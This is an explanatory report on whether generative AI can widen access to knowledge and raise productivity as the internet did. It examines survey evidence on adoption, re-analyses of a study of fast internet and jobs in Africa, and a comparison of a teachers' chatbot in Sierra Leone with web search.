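# Whether generative AI can widen access to knowledge and raise productivity as the internet did

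## The argument and what would count as evidence for it

Generative AI is software that learns from large bodies of examples to produce text, code, images or other content on request. Large language models, the kind that works with text, underlie ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, and rival chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. Some economists and technologists expect these tools to follow the path of the internet by making knowledge easier to obtain and use, which should help more people start firms and should raise output per hour worked, or labour productivity.

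The argument has four steps: knowledge becomes easier to obtain, people use it, their output rises, and the gains spread through new firms and the whole economy. Each step can happen without the next. A shopkeeper may have access to a free chatbot but never use it. An office worker may write reports in half the time but spend the time saved on reports that nobody needs. A firm whose staff get more done may take customers from a rival, leaving the country's total output about the same.

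Each link in the argument needs its own evidence. To show that knowledge has become easier to get, a researcher has to compare the money and time that a good answer takes by each route. Surveys and usage records show whether people use the tools. For output, the best evidence is a randomised trial, which assigns people or firms by chance to receive something or not, so that researchers can attribute later differences to it. Where nobody can assign the technology by chance, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by an event with the change in a less affected group. The claim that matters most, that gains spread through the economy, is the hardest to test and rests on the weakest kind of evidence, because national statistics also reflect interest rates, epidemics and many other influences, and researchers have no version of the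 United States without chatbots for comparison.

### What each technology makes cheap

The internet made documents easy to find and copy. For example, a woman who makes jam at home might want to know whether she must charge sales tax. Once the tax office had put its rules online, she could read them at home, but she still had to find the right page, understand its terms and decide which paragraph covered jam. With a language model, she can describe her business in her own words. The model selects the rules that seem to apply, combines them and adapts the answer to her case, and she can ask about anything she doesn't understand. The model makes it easier for her to apply knowledge, for which she would once have needed training or an accountant.

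The comparison with the internet could understate the effect of generative AI, because documents are most useful to people who can already read and apply them, and a tool that does some of the applying might help more people. But a model's answer about, say, an official rule can be wrong without looking wrong, and the reader still needs the official page to check it. Generative AI therefore reduces the effort of getting an answer more than the effort of getting a reliable one.

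People also use generative AI for much besides asking questions. In August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked American workers who had used it in the previous week what they had used it for at work. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that the most common use was writing messages and other communications, at 57%, while 49% had searched for facts or information and 42% had written software. A productivity gain from generative AI may therefore come from easier drafting as well as easier access to knowledge, and a study that measures only the total gain cannot show how much each contributed.

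### A technology for every industry, and for research

Most inventions raise productivity growth only while firms are adopting them, and growth falls back once the market is full. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, published in the spring of 2026, Baily, Byrne and colleagues asked whether generative AI belongs to either of two kinds of invention with longer effects. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the internet, must be widely adopted, prompt further inventions in many industries, and keep improving, which sets off new rounds of adoption and invention. An "invention in the method of invention", such as the microscope, makes research itself more efficient. The title of an earlier working paper by the same economists included the phrase "Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?", in which the light bulb stands for a useful product, the dynamo for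 a source of power for every industry, and the microscope for an instrument of discovery.

They rely on surveys for evidence of adoption, which the report examines more closely below. Their leading example of a follow-on invention is ChatGPT itself. Before it, people used OpenAI's models through Python programs or a website called the OpenAI Playground. ChatGPT's chat window opened the models to everyone else. Assistants inside existing software followed, and then agents, which pursue a goal over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, reads and changes a programmer's files and runs tests, whereas earlier tools suggested single lines.

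For the improvement test, Baily and colleagues exclude gains that developers achieved by adding computing power and data, because labour productivity rises only when the same spending yields more. The record is still strong. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. In 2007 a $349 graphics processor, the type of chip on which these models run, performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second; in 2024 a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion. The price per trillion calculations a second fell from about $1,160 to about $20.

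Their case that generative AI is also an invention in the method of invention is weaker. They list plausible uses: repairing imperfect telescope images, finding patterns in large bodies of text, simulating parts of drug discovery, and drafting literature reviews and grant applications. They leave open whether the drafting saves time once a researcher has checked the result. As evidence of actual change, they cite a 50% rise in American patents related to AI, but that rise had happened by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. They also count about 60 listed companies a quarter that, from 2023, mentioned AI near words such as "research" in their communications. This shows that managers were talking about AI in research, but it is weak evidence of what the research produced.

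Baily and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive" and expect a noteworthy rise in labour productivity, but they are unsure of its size and date for several reasons. Firms that were digital from their founding adopt such tools most easily, while others must first reorganise. Companies are investing in data centres that they cannot put to other uses if demand disappoints. When they wrote, economists and computer scientists still disagreed over whether models learn the laws behind what they read or a large stock of rules of thumb. Finally, earlier digital technology, including machine learning, already contributes to the current growth rate, and that contribution may be fading. Generative AI would have to replace it before growth rose, so the growth rate could stay the same even if generative AI had a real effect.

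### How fast people have taken it up

Bick, Blandin and Deming compared how quickly people adopted three technologies, choosing a starting date for each: August 1981 for the personal computer, when IBM released its first; April 1995 for the internet, when the US government retired its own network and let commercial traffic through; and November 2022 for generative AI, when ChatGPT launched. By August 2024, less than two years later, 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. The internet took about five years to reach a similar share, and the personal computer about twelve.

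Use has since risen from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the quarterly series that Bick, Blandin and Deming publish from the same survey. The series puts use in the summer of 2024 five points above the figure first published, so the old and new numbers are not directly comparable. After three and a half years, use of generative AI was close to the 66% that personal computers had reached after twenty years.

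Generative AI's lead over the personal computer is smaller at work. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* put use on the job at 28% in 2024, close to the personal computer's 25% early in its life. In the later journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming judged that workplace adoption was faster than the computer's, but by a smaller margin than overall adoption. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Equitable Growth's reprint of a column by the survey's economists, reports that the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026.

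It is unclear how much the speed of adoption proves. Generative AI spread quickly partly because the computer and the internet had spread before it. Early computer users had to buy a machine, and early internet users needed a machine and a connection. A chatbot runs on the phones and computers people already own, and many such tools cost little or nothing, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Early data on computer use are also limited. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that researchers could measure it no earlier than three years after launch.

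Wide use does not mean heavy use. By the Stanford lab's count, nearly 90% of surveyed users said they used the tools every week, but only a quarter used them every day. The Equitable Growth column calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the workers who perform them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

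Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated in 2024 that generative AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all American working hours. Several trials had found gains of around 25% on the tasks they tested. Multiplying the two, they calculated that generative AI could raise labour productivity across the economy by between 0.1% and 0.9%. By late 2024 their estimate of assisted hours had risen to between 1% and 7%, and workers reported time savings worth 1.4% of all hours. The calculation assumes that gains on tested tasks hold for all other assisted hours and that workers use the time saved productively, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

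### Why surveys of firms disagree

Estimates of AI use differ much more for firms than for people. Baily and colleagues compare the Census Bureau's estimate that about 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026 with the 88% in a survey that the consultancy McKinsey published in November 2025. The gap is almost as wide in newer figures. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, tabulates the Census results and gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Its figure for March is about 19%, a little above the one Baily and colleagues quote. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports 89% from a survey in May and June.

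Most of the gap comes from whom each survey counts. The Census Bureau samples American firms of all sizes and counts each one equally. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, notes that 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56% of the workforce. Large firms use AI more, so weighting firms by employment raises the result. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts AI use at 18% of firms for the winter of 2025 to 2026, and at 32% when weighted by employment. A survey of senior executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, also weighted by employment, gave 78% in November 2025.

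McKinsey's respondents are even less like the typical firm. Of the 1,719 respondents, spread across 97 countries, 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Baily and colleagues call an earlier round of the survey a convenience sample, meaning that McKinsey did not choose the respondents at random. The 89% figure is a reasonable estimate for large companies around the world but a poor one for the average American business.

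The wording of the question also affects the reported rate. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions" because, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains, the old question was not meant to pick up simple tasks like drafting emails. In Allen's comparison, the reported rate among manufacturers was 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, higher under the new wording. A single trend line through both periods would therefore show a surge that did not happen. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The national figure barely moved after that change, to 24.2% and then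 25.0%.

Survey results also depend on who answers. About one respondent in ten tells the Census Bureau that they do not know whether their firm uses AI, and Allen suggests that executives may now feel some pressure to say that it does. Payment records avoid that problem but have others. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes an index from the payments company Ramp, in which 55.9% of the firms in its transaction data paid for an AI product in September 2026. The index misses free tools and counts unused subscriptions. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI that month, which is true of Ramp's customers but is more than double the Census figure for American businesses overall.

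The hope behind the argument about cheap knowledge is that small firms will gain what only large ones could afford, so the Census figure for AI use among firms is the most relevant measure. By that measure, three in four American firms were not yet using AI in the autumn of 2026.

### Doubts about the later links

People may hold back from using AI because its answers can be wrong. The occupational data in the Equitable Growth column are consistent with this. A standard measure based on the nature of the work predicts that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but 16.8% do. Use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for examining documents for accuracy and compliance, where privacy rules apply and mistakes have serious consequences. Someone is responsible for the result in these tasks, and an AI draft saves little work if a qualified person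 must check every line.

Another doubt is that cheap access may most help people who already know what to ask and can spot a bad reply. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* gives this some support. It reports that, in the survey behind *Firm Data on AI*, larger, more productive and higher-paying firms are more likely to use AI. Among workers, use is highest in computing and professional jobs. But the Equitable Growth column also reports that age, education and sex explain little of why some workers use AI for more tasks than others doing similar work. Experience with the tools, which people can acquire, explains more. Allen concludes that adoption figures alone cannot show whether AI favours the largest firms or helps small ones to compete. Finding out would take a study of what users produced, with weaker and stronger users measured separately.

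The oldest doubt is about how long productivity gains take to appear. In 1987 Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize in economics that year, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Baily and colleagues date the foundations of modern computing to the end of the 1940s, some fifty years before the surge in productivity that economists credit to it. In the United States, that surge ran from about 1995 to 2004. They attribute the delay to complementary investment, meaning the training, redesigned work and new products a firm needs before a new technology makes it more productive. Measured productivity can fall while firms make these investments, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

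Given this history, believers can read flat productivity statistics as a sign that gains are still to come, while sceptics can take them at face value. A theory that predicts no visible effect for an unstated number of years is hard to refute, so the delay argument is useful only when it also predicts something visible now, such as gains in the firms that have already reorganised.

All the evidence from trials and company records also lags behind the technology. A careful study can take a year or more to design, run and publish, and models improve in the meantime, so most published research tested models far weaker than those of late 2026. Many of the tools studied answered questions in a chat window, which is different from an agent that edits files and runs its own tests. An old result probably understates what a current model can do on the same task. The benefit to the user may not have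 grown as much, because a model that can do the whole job may leave her with less to learn or sell. A finding means little without the name of the model and the dates of the study, and a disappointing result from 2023 should count for less than one from 2026.

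## What fast internet did when it reached Africa

One of the best examples for people who expect generative AI to follow the internet's path comes from Africa, where undersea cables brought fast connections to one coastal country after another around 2010. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, Hjort and Poulsen (2019) used the cables' landing dates to estimate the effect on jobs and reported large gains. Two other economists have since reanalyzed the data, and much of the result has weakened.

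In 2000 the whole of Africa had less international bandwidth than Luxembourg. This seriously limited African users, because most of what they wanted to reach was on servers abroad. Even Rwanda's 14 leading commercial websites were hosted in Europe or the United States, where hosting cost far less. Within each country, a "backbone" of main cables, much of it following old telephone lines, already linked the larger towns to the coast. When engineers connected a new undersea cable to the backbone, the whole network of main cables could immediately carry faster traffic, since signals lose little speed along fibre.

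### How the comparison works

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in towns that got fast internet with the change over the same period in towns that didn't. Comparing the two groups at a single point in time would mislead because companies lay cables where they expect customers, and comparing a town only with its own past would mislead because other things changed in those years, including the 2008 financial crisis.

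Hjort and Poulsen dated each country's connection to the quarter in which its first new cable went live. This was the third quarter of 2009 for Kenya, Mozambique, South Africa and Tanzania, the third quarter of 2010 for Benin, Ghana, Madagascar, Nigeria, Senegal and Togo, and the second quarter of 2012 for the Democratic Republic of Congo and Namibia. They counted places within 500 metres of the backbone as connected, used places from there out to about 10 kilometres as the comparison group, and dropped everything further away. They then used household surveys from before and after each country's connection date to measure how employment changed in each group.

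Suppose the share of people in work rises from 60% to 66% beside the backbone, and from 62% to 64% a few kilometres off. The first group gained six percentage points and the second gained two, so the estimated effect is four points. The two-point rise in the comparison group stands for what would have happened without the cable. A regression does the same sum for all the countries together:

employment = β × (cable landed × near the backbone) + place effect + country-and-year effect + error

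The product in brackets equals 1 for someone who lives near the backbone in a country whose cable has landed, and 0 for everyone else. The place effect removes lasting differences between locations, and the country-and-year effect removes anything that affected a whole country in a given year. β is the estimated effect of fast internet after both adjustments.

This comparison is valid only if both groups would have followed parallel paths without the cable. Hjort and Poulsen had good reasons to think they would have. Geography largely determined the order in which countries got a cable. In South Africa, which surveys its workforce every quarter, employment in the two groups moved almost identically until the cable landed in mid-2009. Living near a main road or a power line had no similar effect, so the estimate does not simply reflect better infrastructure. Hjort and Poulsen also assigned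 random false landing dates to places in South Africa 500 times, and few of these assignments produced an effect as large as the real dates did.

The weak point is the 500-metre cutoff. In a comment that shares the original paper's title, *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, Roodman (2024) argued that the cutoff has no clear technical basis. Most Africans get broadband from cell towers, whose signals travel much further than that, and a worker can live well beyond 500 metres from an employer who has a connection. Most of the location data are also too coarse for such a narrow band. To protect people's privacy, one of the surveys shifts the recorded position of each village or neighbourhood by up to two kilometres in towns and usually up to five in the countryside.

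Roodman checked the sorting of people into connected and comparison groups against maps of strong 3G mobile coverage in 2014. In another of the surveys, 52% of the connected group had coverage, compared with 69% of the comparison group, when the connected group should have had more. He then used more carefully checked locations and compared people within about 11 kilometres of the backbone with people 11 to 22 kilometres away. The shares became 75% and 33%, so his wider zones separate people with broadband from people without it much better.

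The choice of zones also affects whether the cables seem to have changed internet use. Hjort and Poulsen estimated that measured speeds rose by about 35% in connected places relative to the others, and that the share of people going online daily rose by eight percentage points, from a base of about 10%. With Roodman's wider zones, neither gain is detectable. He accepts that the cables brought Africa more bandwidth, but questions whether places near the backbone gained enough more than places further away for these data to detect the difference. If both gained about equally, comparing them cannot show how the internet affected jobs.

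### Employment

Hjort and Poulsen used the Demographic and Health Surveys in eight countries, the Afrobarometer opinion surveys in nine, and South Africa's labour force survey. The first two overlap, so they cover 12 countries in all. The table shows the estimated rise in the share of people in work, in percentage points, first as originally published and then in Roodman's versions. "Junctions" are the points on the backbone from which local lines and towers branch off.

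| Survey | Original estimate | Corrected data, original zones | Wider zones around cables | Wider zones around junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic and Health Surveys (8 countries) | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Afrobarometer (9 countries) | 7.7 | 0.6 | 3.8 | −2.6 |
| South African labour force survey | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Weighted average | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The original figures are large. In the eight-country group, 68% of people had work before the cables came, so a gain of 4.6 percentage points is a rise of about 7%. In South Africa, employment was falling across the country after the financial crisis, and the gain was a smaller fall near the backbone. People there also worked longer hours than the comparison group.

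Hjort and Poulsen tested whether the new jobs had moved from nearby places. They split the area between 500 metres and 3.5 kilometres from the backbone into bands and found no sign of job losses in any of them. They also found no sign that people had moved towards the cables in South Africa or Tanzania, the two countries with usable migration data.

Some of the drop in the second column comes from correcting mistakes. The original code left out interviews held outside the survey's official calendar year. Restoring them doubled the eight-country sample and cut the effect by a third. In the Afrobarometer data, Hjort and Poulsen had excluded people who were neither working nor looking for work. When Roodman counted them as not working and used the better locations, the effect nearly disappeared. Sangnier (2023), in *A (partial) replication study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, reproduced the published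 estimate from the same survey, but when he removed South Africa, it fell by about 40% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Roodman's averages of 0.4 and 0.5 points have a standard error of 0.9, which rules out the original average of 3.6 points but not a gain of about two. The most favourable of the three sources is also the least suited to the method, because its surveys were almost nine years apart on average. Togo's were in 1998 and 2013, and much besides the internet changed there in those fifteen years. The evidence is therefore consistent with either a modest gain in jobs near the cables or no gain.

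### Who gained

In rich countries, computers and broadband have mostly favoured educated workers, but Hjort and Poulsen found a more even pattern in Africa. In the eight-country group, employment rose by 6.1 percentage points among people who had finished only primary school, 4.7 among those who had finished secondary school and 6.7 among those with higher education. People who had not finished primary school gained nothing in those eight countries, although in the Afrobarometer countries they gained as much as anyone.

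Nearly all the extra employment was in skilled occupations, which rose by 4.4 percentage points in the eight countries and 1.4 in South Africa, while unskilled employment barely changed. Hjort and Poulsen used the International Labour Organization's broad definition of skilled work, which includes clerks, shop staff and service workers, and 58% of people in the eight countries already held such a job. The chance of holding a skilled job rose by 11.9 points for the best-educated, against 3.3 for people whose schooling ended at primary or secondary level.

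Re-analysis has not supported this tilt towards skilled work. Sangnier ran the original code on the original South African data and got a rise of 1.2 points for skilled jobs and 1.0 for unskilled ones, neither of which was statistically significant. In the eight-country data, restoring the missing interviews gave 1.3 points for skilled work and 1.8 for unskilled. With Roodman's wider zones, people in those countries who had finished only primary school still gained between three and four points, while the estimates for people with higher education turned slightly negative. If any gain is left, it seems to have gone to people with little schooling, but this finding depends on the survey with the nine-year gaps.

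### Firms and incomes

The evidence on new firms comes only from South Africa, where companies must register with a government commission. Hjort and Poulsen counted registrations and closures by postcode from 2007 to 2014. Net firm entry, meaning new firms minus closures, rose by about 23% per quarter near the backbone, using the same 500-metre cutoff as the other results. More firms opened and fewer closed. The rise was largest in finance, at about 16%, followed by services at 12%, but Hjort and Poulsen had to guess each firm's industry from words in its name and could do so for only two-thirds of firms. The registry covers only formal businesses, so an informal trader who registered after years in business would count as a new firm. Sangnier could not rerun this result because access to the data is restricted, and Roodman did not test it.

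Ethiopia is landlocked, but its backbone connects to a cable that lands in Djibouti. To measure productivity there, Hjort and Poulsen used the country's yearly survey of manufacturers with ten or more workers, following 1,103 firms from 2006 to 2013. They estimated how much value a firm would normally produce from its labour and capital, then checked whether firms near the backbone began to produce more than that. Productivity in this sense, which economists call total factor productivity, rose by about 13%. The same firms also took on 16% to 22% more workers.

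Roodman found no clear rise in hiring when he used wider zones, but this test is also weak, because almost every factory in the survey stood within 11 kilometres of a cable. That left only 4 observations in the comparison group, against 3,170 in the connected group. Measuring distance from junctions instead of cables raised the comparison group only to 178. He did not re-estimate productivity, so the 13% figure is plausible but unconfirmed, and it covers one industry in one country.

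The export results are the weakest, although they draw on World Bank surveys of firms in Ghana, Kenya, Mauritania, Nigeria, Senegal and Tanzania. After the cables came, firms in connected cities exported much more, and the share that emailed clients rose by 13 percentage points from 38%. The surveys record a firm's location only by city, so Hjort and Poulsen called these results "more suggestive than the rest of our analysis". Roodman then showed that the entire estimate came from Nigeria. In each of the other five countries, the cities surveyed both before and after the cables came were either all connected or all unconnected, so connected cities could not be compared with unconnected ones. For Nigeria, the location field gives the state instead of the city, and states are far too large to show how close a firm was to a cable.

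Hjort and Poulsen estimated incomes across all 12 countries from satellite pictures of lights at night, a common substitute where income data are poor. Light rose by 2.4% to 3.3% in connected places. But the US Air Force programme that took the pictures switched satellites between 2009 and 2010, just as the first cables went live, and the total light recorded worldwide jumped by more than half. After allowing for the switch, Roodman put the effect at between 0.2% and 1.8%, and thought some distortion remained.

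### What the design leaves out

Even if every original estimate were right, the estimates would not show which uses of the internet created jobs. The cables brought higher speeds, lower prices and new users at the same time. Hjort and Poulsen describe many possible routes to more jobs: Nairobi start-ups selling handmade goods abroad, call centres and other outsourced office work in South Africa, online shops in Nigeria, and software that links Kenyan tea factories to the farmers who supply them. They could not determine how much each contributed. Most of these routes involve finding customers and coordinating deliveries. Looking up information may also have mattered, but no result in the study isolates its effect, and the case for generative AI depends on the effect of easier access to knowledge.

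The design also misses gains that a whole country shared. If a bank in the capital used its new connection to serve customers everywhere more cheaply, the country-and-year effect would remove that gain from the estimate. The results therefore cannot substitute for national figures like those for the American productivity surge of 1995 to 2004.

Two other studies, which Hjort and Poulsen cite, come closer to showing what people used better communications for. Robert Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007) followed fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala as mobile phones arrived. Before then, the price of fish could differ widely between markets along the same coast. Phones let sellers find out where buyers were short of fish, and the differences largely disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose while consumers paid less. It helped that the fishermen needed only one fact, the day's price, and already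 knew what to do with it.

In Norway the gains were less evenly shared. Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad found in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (2015) that when broadband became available, the wages and productivity of highly skilled workers rose relative to those of other workers. Broadband helped people whose jobs involved analysis and judgement, and took over some of the routine tasks that less-skilled workers did. How evenly a technology's gains are shared may depend on the economy it enters as much as on the technology itself.

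### Coverage and use

Cables and phone signals make the internet available, but they don't ensure that people use it. In 2013, several years after the first cables landed, 13% of Africans used the internet, compared with 36% of people worldwide, although more than half of adults in African cities owned a device that could go online. Before the cables landed, 8% of the people Hjort and Poulsen classed as connected, because they lived near the backbone network, went online every day, compared with 11% of those further away.

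Broadband in Africa has since spread mainly through mobile networks. By Roodman's count, wireless broadband subscriptions grew from 51 million in 2012 to 448 million in 2021, while wired ones grew from 2 million to 7 million. Recent estimates suggest that about 85% of people in sub-Saharan Africa live within reach of a mobile broadband signal and about 37% are online, so nearly half the population has coverage but doesn't use it.

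Cost is part of the reason. Hjort and Poulsen note that the cables sharply lowered the price of international capacity, and that lower prices matter more where people cannot easily borrow to buy a phone or pay for data. Chatbot users also need a signal, a device and money for data, and they must be able to put a question into words and read the answer as well. The teachers in Sierra Leone who used a chatbot through their phones already met most of these requirements, unlike the people whom neither technology has reached.

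### Four measures for the later cases

The African evidence suggests four things to look for in the cases that follow. The first is how many people are employed. A study that finds workers finish tasks faster does not measure this, because their employer may respond by hiring more people or fewer.

The second is firm entry, net of closures. A technology that makes it easier to register a company may produce many firms that soon close, which a count of registrations alone would not show. The South African figure of 23% is net, so a rise in American business applications after ChatGPT would not be directly comparable.

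The Ethiopian productivity estimate compares what a factory produces with all the labour and capital it uses. This is a stricter test than output per hour, which a company could raise by buying expensive AI tools without producing more relative to its total labour and capital.

The last measure is who gained, by schooling and type of job. Hjort and Poulsen's most hopeful finding was that people with only primary education found work about as often as graduates, and they found it more often than graduates in Roodman's version of the eight-country data. If generative AI widens access to knowledge in the same way, people with less training should gain at least as much as experts.

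## Teachers in Sierra Leone with a chatbot and with web search

The cable studies cannot separate the effect of easier access to information from everything else that fast internet brought to Africa. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) isolated access to information. They took questions that teachers in Sierra Leone had sent to an AI chatbot, entered them into Google, and compared the cost and quality of the chatbot's answers and the search results. This directly tests whether generative AI makes knowledge easier to obtain, which is the first step in the argument.

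### The teachers and their chatbot

Teachers constantly need facts, examples and exercises, and those in Sierra Leone have few places to find them. Income per person was about $509 in 2021. Primary schools have 42 pupils per teacher, and only 19% of the teachers in the researchers' survey had a bachelor's degree. In 2020 about a third of secondary schools had electricity and 8% had internet access, compared with 6% and 1% of primary schools. Mobile coverage is much wider. A signal reached 86% of schools, though it was often good enough only for calls and texts, and 91% of the surveyed teachers used the messaging app WhatsApp every day.

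The British consultancy Fab Inc. put its chatbot inside WhatsApp as a contact called theTeacher.AI. The system sent each message to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, along with about a page of standing instructions that limited the chatbot to school matters and told it to reply in short, simple English. GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the best models available when the project began.

Teachers and head teachers from government schools and from EducAid, a non-profit school network, attended training that lasted one to several hours. Björkegren and colleagues analysed the 40,350 questions that 469 of them sent over 17 months. They included only people who sent at least one question after their training day. Another 60 people with a known training date did not, so the usage figures leave out those least interested in the chatbot.

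Most of the 469 teachers used the chatbot lightly. The median teacher sent about three questions a month, all on about one day, while the most active tenth sent 21 or more on about five days. In the first month after training, 70% of teachers used the chatbot. By the seventeenth month, which only the earliest groups had reached, about a quarter still did. The logs may miss some users, because 40% of surveyed teachers said they had lent colleagues their phones to ask it something.

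Teachers used web search even less. Only 25% of those surveyed said they searched the web at least monthly to help with teaching, and 3% did so daily, whereas 53% used the chatbot at least once every 30 days on average. The survey took place after the teachers got the chatbot, so some may have searched more before, although only five said they had stopped searching because of it. EducAid, which took part in the rollout, also ran the survey, so some teachers may have given answers to please it, a problem the message logs don't have.

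About 69% of the teachers' conversations with the chatbot were requests for facts or for explanations of a concept. Planning lessons and setting tests made up 11%, and help with writing 5%. American office workers, by contrast, most often use generative AI to draft messages. Because the teachers mainly used the chatbot to look things up, it is fair to compare it with a search engine.

### What a page costs and what an answer costs

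Björkegren and colleagues entered a random eighth of the opening questions into the Sierra Leonean version of Google, which has about 97% of the country's search market. They used an internet address in the capital, Freetown, and settings that imitated a cheap phone common in the region. They collected the top five results for each question and, for 1,000 of the questions, measured how much data a phone would use to load the pages.

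The average web page took 2,499 kilobytes to load, about 3,100 times the 0.80 kilobytes of the average chatbot answer. Pages were longer, with an average of 3,311 words of main text against 156 in an answer, but that much plain text takes up only about 20 kilobytes. Most of the rest is pictures, fonts, code and advertisements. When one teacher asked for the history of basketball, the chatbot sent 276 words in under two kilobytes. One of Google's top results, a page of about 1,000 words on a basketball podcast's site, took more than nine megabytes to load.

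Sierra Leone's mobile networks charged about $1.01 per gigabyte. The researchers calculated the two costs as follows:

cost of a page = price per gigabyte × gigabytes loaded

cost of an answer = price per gigabyte × gigabytes sent + price per input token × tokens in the instructions and question + price per output token × tokens in the answer

A thousand average web pages come to 2,499,000 kilobytes, or 2.38 gigabytes (at 1,048,576 kilobytes per gigabyte), which cost $2.41 at $1.01 per gigabyte. A thousand chatbot answers cost $0.30, or 87% less. They come to only 800 kilobytes, which cost less than a tenth of a cent to send. Almost all of the $0.30 is OpenAI's charge for running the model, which is based on the number of tokens (words or parts of words). About two-thirds of that charge pays for the standing instructions, which the system sends twice with every question to make them harder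 to override.

The result depends heavily on the year, as the table of costs per thousand shows.

| US dollars per thousand | September 2022 | September 2023 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, average | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Web pages, median | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| AI answers, main estimate | 30.70 | 2.38 | 0.30 |
| AI answers, instructions sent once | 17.00 | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| AI answers, with the longest possible chat history | 75.10 | 5.71 | 0.63 |

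In 2022 an AI answer cost nearly 13 times as much as a web page. A year later the two cost about the same, and by September 2024 the answer cost an eighth as much. The $0.30 is the price of GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024. The teachers' answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which offered no real saving at its September 2023 price. The evidence of low cost and good quality therefore comes from different models. This probably does not weaken the conclusion, because GPT-4o mini correctly answered the three questions that the researchers had confirmed GPT-3.5 Turbo got wrong.

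The chatbot remains cheaper than web search under less favourable assumptions, but by a smaller margin. In a long conversation, the system sends the earlier messages along with each new question, which raises the cost to as much as $0.63 per thousand answers. The saving over the median web page is then 65%. The estimate for search is cautious, since it leaves out Google's results page and assumes that the teacher opens only one link. Loading 16 of the pages by hand used about five times as much data as the automatic measure had recorded.

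Teachers pay for the data that web pages use, but Fab Inc.'s project paid OpenAI for the model, so teachers got the chatbot free. As long as someone else pays for the model, a teacher who uses the chatbot saves nearly the whole cost of searching the web.

At three questions a month and one page each, though, the median teacher would save less than one cent a month on data by using the chatbot instead of search. That would hardly change a teacher's habits, even on Sierra Leonean pay, so the cost of data cannot be the main reason that teachers preferred the chatbot. Time is a better explanation. On a 2G connection carrying 100 kilobits a second, the average web page would take more than three minutes to load, and the chatbot's answer less than a tenth of a second. When surveyed about why they chose the chatbot over search, 85% of teachers said that it gave a useful answer right away, 78% that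 it was more concise and 65% that it worked better with their connection.

### Local knowledge

Only 2.2% of the search results came from websites with a Sierra Leonean address. Björkegren and colleagues classify 86% as American, but they include every address ending in .com or .org, and some of the most frequent, such as byjus.com and vedantu.com, belong to Indian education companies. The 86% figure is therefore too high, but the scarcity of Sierra Leonean pages is harder to dispute.

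Most of the local results came from the education ministry, and 92% of the ministry's were PDF files laid out for printing. One teacher asked how to teach fractions to eleven-year-olds. Google's results included the ministry's own lesson plans for that class, in a document of about 50,000 words that would be very hard to use on a small phone. The chatbot's 123-word answer suggested cutting up fruit and sharing a cake. This advice was easier to use but not specific to Sierra Leone. The chatbot's standing instructions did not mention the country, and it had no access to the ministry's plans. A better system would have found the right page of the local document and sent it.

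For 74% of the questions, at least one of Google's top five pages contained most of the main ideas in the chatbot's answer, according to ratings by another language model. Most of what the teachers learned was already on the web, but the chatbot saved them the work of choosing a page, loading it and finding the relevant part.

### How good the answers were

Björkegren and colleagues recruited 25 teachers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each teacher rated replies to ten questions drawn at random from a set of 100. The reply was the chatbot's answer two-thirds of the time and the text of one of the top five web pages otherwise. The teachers did not know where any reply came from.

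On a five-point scale, they rated the chatbot's answers 1.23 points higher for relevance, 1.12 for helpfulness and 0.6 for correct information. They reported inaccurate information in 10% of the chatbot's answers and in 31% of the web texts. The researchers confirmed errors in at least three of the 100 chatbot answers. In one, the chatbot wrote that English has no two-letter words and then listed some.

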